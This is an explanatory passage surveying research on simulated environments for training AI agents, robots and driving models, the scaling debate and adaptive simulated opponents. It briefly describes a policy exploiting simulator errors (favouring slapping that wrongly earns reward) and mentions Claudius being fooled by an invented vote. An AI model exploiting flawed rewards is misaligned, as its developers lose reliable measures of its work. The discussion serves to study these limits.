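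*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a simulated environment. A language model starts with a short description, such as "an online shopping platform", and writes ten tasks a user might want done. It then designs a database to support those tasks, fills it with invented records, and writes the tools the agent will use to read and change them. Finally, it writes code that compares the database before and after an attempt, to help a second model judge whether the agent succeeded. An environment costs about 57 cents to build and has 35 tools on average.

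The team built 1,000 environments and trained agents on 526 of them. The table shows results for a model with 8 billion parameters on three outside tests.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 (using software tools) | 53.8 | 65.9 |
| τ²-bench (customer service with simulated customers) | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| MCP-Universe (real online services) | 6.7 | 11.2 |

Training required a variety of environments. A smaller model became much worse when trained on only 10 environments, but improved greatly with 100 and further with 526. Training worked even though the environments were imperfect. Two AI reviewers examined a sample of 100 environments and found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, but most of these bugs affected only a few tools or unusual requests.

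Training also worked better when exact code simulated the services than when a language model improvised their replies. When GPT-5 made up the replies, the trained agent scored 52.5 on BFCLv3, slightly below the untrained model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which expanded a few real recordings into 4,000 environments simulated by a language model, likewise reports that the quality of the simulating model matters.

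The gains were much smaller on hard tasks. On BFCLv3, the agent improved by 26.7 points on tasks that needed few tool calls but by only 1.1 points on those that needed many. Wang and colleagues conclude that success on hard tasks depends more on abilities the model already has.

### A ceiling set by variety

Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, studied the same question at Apple by training 849 models on different selections from 458,752 generated tasks. The models learned by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts. Each selection had a number of apps *A*, tasks per app *T*, starting databases per task *S* and batches of data *D*, most of them irrelevant to the task. The researchers predicted a model's score with the formula

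score = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(*A*·*S*·*D*)) · σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ *T*)^ν,

where σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1 and the other letters are fitted constants. As *T* grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the score stops rising at the value of the first. More tasks in the same apps therefore bring a model closer to a ceiling, while more apps and more varied data raise it.

The best number of apps depended on the number of tasks. With 64 to 512 tasks, models did best with 8 apps, probably because they could learn those apps properly. With 4,096 or more tasks, 64 apps were clearly best. The researchers fitted the formula to their smaller training runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 16 times as much computing. Its average error was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for a formula based only on the number of tasks.

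The skills carried over to apps that the models had never used. On the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone and computer tasks, training on the full collection raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 26.4% to 77.0% and a 27-billion-parameter model's score from 61.5% to 81.5%. Many of these tasks combine several apps, although every training task used only one. The mixture of training tasks mattered less for the largest model tested. With 32,768 tasks, the recommended mixture beat a less varied one by 0.3 points for that model, compared with 6.6 points for the smallest.

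Some other results are less informative because the test came from the same source as the training. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reported steady improvement as the number of practice apps rose from 240 to 969, but measured it on apps that the same system had generated. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), agents trained to search for facts about a fictional world did about as well in other fictional worlds. This rules out memorized facts as the explanation for their performance, but it doesn't show how the agents would perform on the real web.

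*EnvHarness* (2026) compared generated environments with an equal number of original ones. An agent drew up a list of reusable skills from one set or the other and then attempted SWE-bench Verified. It scored 50.37 with the generated environments and 52.13 with the original ones. Environments that EnvHarness had adapted to the agent's current weaknesses worked better than either.

### Simulated driving scenes mixed with real ones

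The driving study *SIMSCALE* (2025), by Tian, Li and colleagues, held the amount of real data fixed and added simulated data made from it. Their system turns each recorded street into new practice scenes in four steps:

1. It reconstructs the street in three dimensions, so that a program can draw it from positions where the camera never was.
2. It moves the car off its recorded path, for example towards the edge of the lane or close to another vehicle.
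3. It makes the other cars react, using the Intelligent Driver Model.
4. It supplies a lesson, either by having a planning program work out a safe path for the model to copy or by scoring possible paths with a formula.

Human drivers rarely get into positions they need to recover from, so recordings contain few examples of recovery. Researchers trained driving models on real and simulated scenes together and tested them on a difficult benchmark that scores safety, obedience to traffic rules, progress and comfort. With 10,000 real scenes, adding simulated ones raised the score by 22.4% for a model with a smaller image network and by 12.1% for one with a larger network. The gains did not shrink noticeably with more real data. With the full set of about 100,000 real scenes, adding simulated ones raised the first model's score from 38.3 to 46.9 and the second's from 41.9 to 48.0.

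These results support mixing simulated data with real data, but they don't show that simulation can replace real data. Every simulated scene began as a recording of a real one, and every model also trained on the original recordings. Tian and colleagues kept the real scenes in the mixture partly because flaws in the simulated images could otherwise make the model perform worse.

One type of model got worse once it was trained on as many simulated scenes as real ones. It could produce only one path for each scene, while the simulated examples often showed several good ones. A model that averages a path to the left of an obstacle with a path to the right may drive straight into the obstacle. Another model, which could represent several paths, kept improving.

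The benchmark also somewhat favors simulated training. It has 244 real scenes and 4,164 synthetic ones, which were rendered with the same kind of reconstruction as the training scenes. The two models gained 5.3 and 2.1 points on the real scenes, compared with 7.6 and 6.9 on the synthetic ones. Familiarity with synthetic images may therefore explain part of the improvement, but not all of it. On a broader benchmark made up entirely of real scenes, all the models improved by 0.8 to 2.9 points, though none of them drove a real car.

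The study also tested whether a more realistic simulator helps. Models trained on scenes with more accurate images scored 0.1 to 1.6 points higher than models trained on the same number of scenes with less accurate images. Models trained on 120,000 scenes in which other cars reacted scored 0.7 and 1.1 points higher than models trained on 141,000 scenes in which they did not. But the benchmark's traffic is also simulated, so although this result shows that some reaction is better than none, it does not show that the simulated drivers react as people would.

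### How much real data an agent can do without

He and colleagues looked for the point at which synthetic data starts to harm language-model agents. They kept the total amount of data constant and raised the synthetic share until success fell 5% below the level reached with real data alone.

| What is synthetic | Worth of one synthetic item in an equal mixture, in real items | Synthetic items per real item when success has fallen 5% |
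|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| Tasks | 0.54 | 3.4 |
| Attempts | 0.34 | 1.4 |

By this measure, an agent needs only about one in ten of its environments to be real, but over 40% of its recorded attempts. The researchers attribute this difference to how well each kind of synthetic data is checked. Synthetic environments get a check from outside the model, because faulty code fails when it runs. Synthetic tasks get a weaker check, which is whether a program can verify the answer. Attempts that a model generates for itself get the weakest check, so training on them reinforces the model's existing habits.

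However, an interpreter can only check that a program runs. A simulated shop whose customers never ask for a refund passes this check. The favourable ratio for environments therefore applies to software, where running correctly is most of what matters, but may not apply to simulated people.

### Simulators learned from video

Writing code for every object in a kitchen would take too long, so some developers train a neural network to predict what a camera would show next. Waymo adapted one such network, Genie 3, for its driving simulator. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA and several universities trained a robot simulator.

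The researchers started with an existing NVIDIA video model and trained it further on 44,711 hours of first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. A simulator has to predict the results of commands, but these videos don't record the commands that caused what they show. The researchers therefore trained a separate network to compress the difference between each frame and the next into 32 numbers, then reconstruct the second frame from the first frame and those numbers. Because 32 numbers can't describe a whole picture, they came to represent mainly the movement, and could stand in for the missing commands.

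The researchers then trained the simulator on a smaller set of recordings from a particular robot, with the robot's real commands in place of the 32 numbers. A final stage made it fast enough to produce about 11 frames per second for over a minute.

To find out whether a simulator could replace real tests, researchers took versions of one policy from different points in its training and had each pack fruit into a bag in 20 arrangements, first with a real robot and then in the simulator. People scored videos of both sets of trials. The simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.995, so the simulator ranked the versions almost perfectly. But the simulated rates were often too high, because the simulator did not reproduce subtle failures well.

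A developer could use such a simulator to choose between versions of a policy, but not to decide whether the chosen version is reliable enough to sell. The test was also favourable, because it involved only one task and both the policy and the simulator had trained on recordings of that task.

Training a new policy inside the simulator would be harder. Gao and colleagues say the simulator performs poorly on uncommon actions such as slapping or fast waving. Robot recordings mostly show experts doing tasks properly, while a policy in training tries many odd movements and keeps those that score well. If the simulator wrongly shows a slap putting a pear in the bag, training will favour slapping, much as Kieto's policy learned to avoid fights.

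Training on more video helped modestly with unusual actions. It reduced the squared error in the predicted pixels by roughly 10% on a test with movements such as reaching for an object and missing it. When volunteers compared simulated scenes with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, they preferred the physics of the video-trained version 62.5% of the time. Recordings of policies failing would probably help more than additional video of people acting competently, and the researchers suggest adding recordings of policies at work.

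### The dispute over scaling

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 essay that AI was entering an "era of experience", in which agents would learn mainly from the results of their own actions instead of from human text. They wrote that the agents that had mastered simulated games had not progressed to open-ended real problems, although their argument is often taken as a case for more simulation. They favoured rewards measured in the world, such as a person's heart rate or exam results.

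*EdgeBench* (2026) offers some support for the view that more simulated training closes the gap. It gave five leading agents 134 varied tasks, with at least 12 hours for each, and recorded about 38,000 hours of work. The agents' scores followed a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time, the same shape that describes how benchmark scores rise with more training text. The agents were therefore learning predictably as they worked. But each task supplied informative feedback, which many real jobs do not.

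Mechanize, a company founded by Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, argues that reinforcement learning has so far used too few simulated environments, and that agents will handle unfamiliar tasks much better after training on thousands of varied ones. Mechanize builds such environments, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

The measured curves support the central claim. He and colleagues and Szot and colleagues both found that variety helps more than repetition once there is enough data, and the Apple formula correctly predicted the results of much larger training runs. The curves give less support to the idea that variety alone will be enough to close the gap. The ceiling in the Apple formula rises with the logarithm of variety, so each equal rise requires doubling the number of apps or databases.

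The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a different objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies were building environments to teach models to use a web browser or construct financial models in Excel, and Patel asked why this would be necessary if AI were close to learning as people do. A new employee doesn't need to have practiced with every office program. The AppWorld results partly address this objection, since models trained on single invented apps could combine several unfamiliar ones. But those models had learned by copying a stronger model, so some of that ability may have come from it.

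Erdil has also doubted that AI will automate work soon, despite co-founding Mechanize. When the company was starting, he and Besiroglu gave Patel an interview that opened with the claim that artificial general intelligence was three decades away. Erdil had earlier debated the question with Matthew Barnett in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, posted by someone who had not listened to the recording, they disagreed mainly about whether *agency*, the ability to pursue goals independently over a long time, is much harder to achieve than specialized skill.

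Erdil now expects shorter timelines. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both predictions could come true without much progress on responsive environments, because laundry and most video games do not adapt to what the AI does.

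Patel's view has changed too. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) defends expecting superintelligence by 2030, but maintains that models are still less useful at work because they learn poorly. Both can be true if AI research gives models enough fast, reliable feedback to improve without first learning from slower kinds of work.

The evidence on agency is mixed. The tiny gain on tasks with many tool calls in *Agent World Model* suggests that environments that are cheap to build teach short routines better than long projects. The AppWorld gains suggest otherwise, since those tasks take many steps. Neither study used a model near the size of the leading ones, so they can't settle a disagreement about what those will do by 2029 or 2040.

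### Putting adaptive opponents in the simulator

The environment-scaling curves are even weaker evidence about worlds that respond. The Apple tasks involve no user, and the customers in τ²-bench reply to an agent without learning its habits from one conversation to the next. SimScale's cars follow a formula. A system could improve on all of these curves without getting better at handling the responses that concern Trivedi and colleagues.

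One remedy is to simulate people who adapt, and the two-gate example shows how accurate that simulation would need to be. Suppose an engineer replaces the replayed log with simulated intruders and guesses that 50 in 100 will switch from gate A to the other gate if the guard always watches A. The best policy in that simulator is to watch A on 65% of nights. The table compares this policy with the replay simulator's policy of watching A every night.

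| Real intruders, out of 100, who leave A if the guard always watches it | Caught with the replay policy | Caught with the adaptive simulator's policy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 58.1% | 70% |
| 50 | 30% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 80 | 0% | 51.8% | 52.8% |

If 80 in 100 real intruders leave, the engineer's guess is badly wrong but lowers the guard's catch rate by only one percentage point. Assuming that nobody will leave lowers it by nearly 53 points. Inaccurate simulated opponents can therefore be useful, as long as they respond in the right direction. But if real intruders hardly respond, the same guess lowers the catch rate by about 12 points, because the guard gives up catches at gate A to prevent a reaction that would hardly have occurred. Only observing real intruders can show which case applies.

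When the rules are exact and one side's gain is the other's loss, simulated opponents don't need to resemble people. The program that beat KataGo found a real flaw in it, even though the program was a weak player by human standards.

When the interests of the AI and the people it deals with partly align and partly conflict, it matters more that simulated people behave like real ones. Better AI doesn't guarantee this, since stronger language models are not reliably better at imitating customers. Self-play can produce simulated drivers and partners that adapt, as in Gigaflow, but their habits may still differ from people's, even when the training includes some human data.

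Simulated opponents are also limited to the actions that somebody has given them. The engineer's program contains only two gates for intruders to choose between, so no amount of training will teach them to climb the wall. Similarly, a simulator whose customers could only bargain for discounts, however cleverly they adapted, would not have prepared Claudius for the employee who told it about an invented vote.
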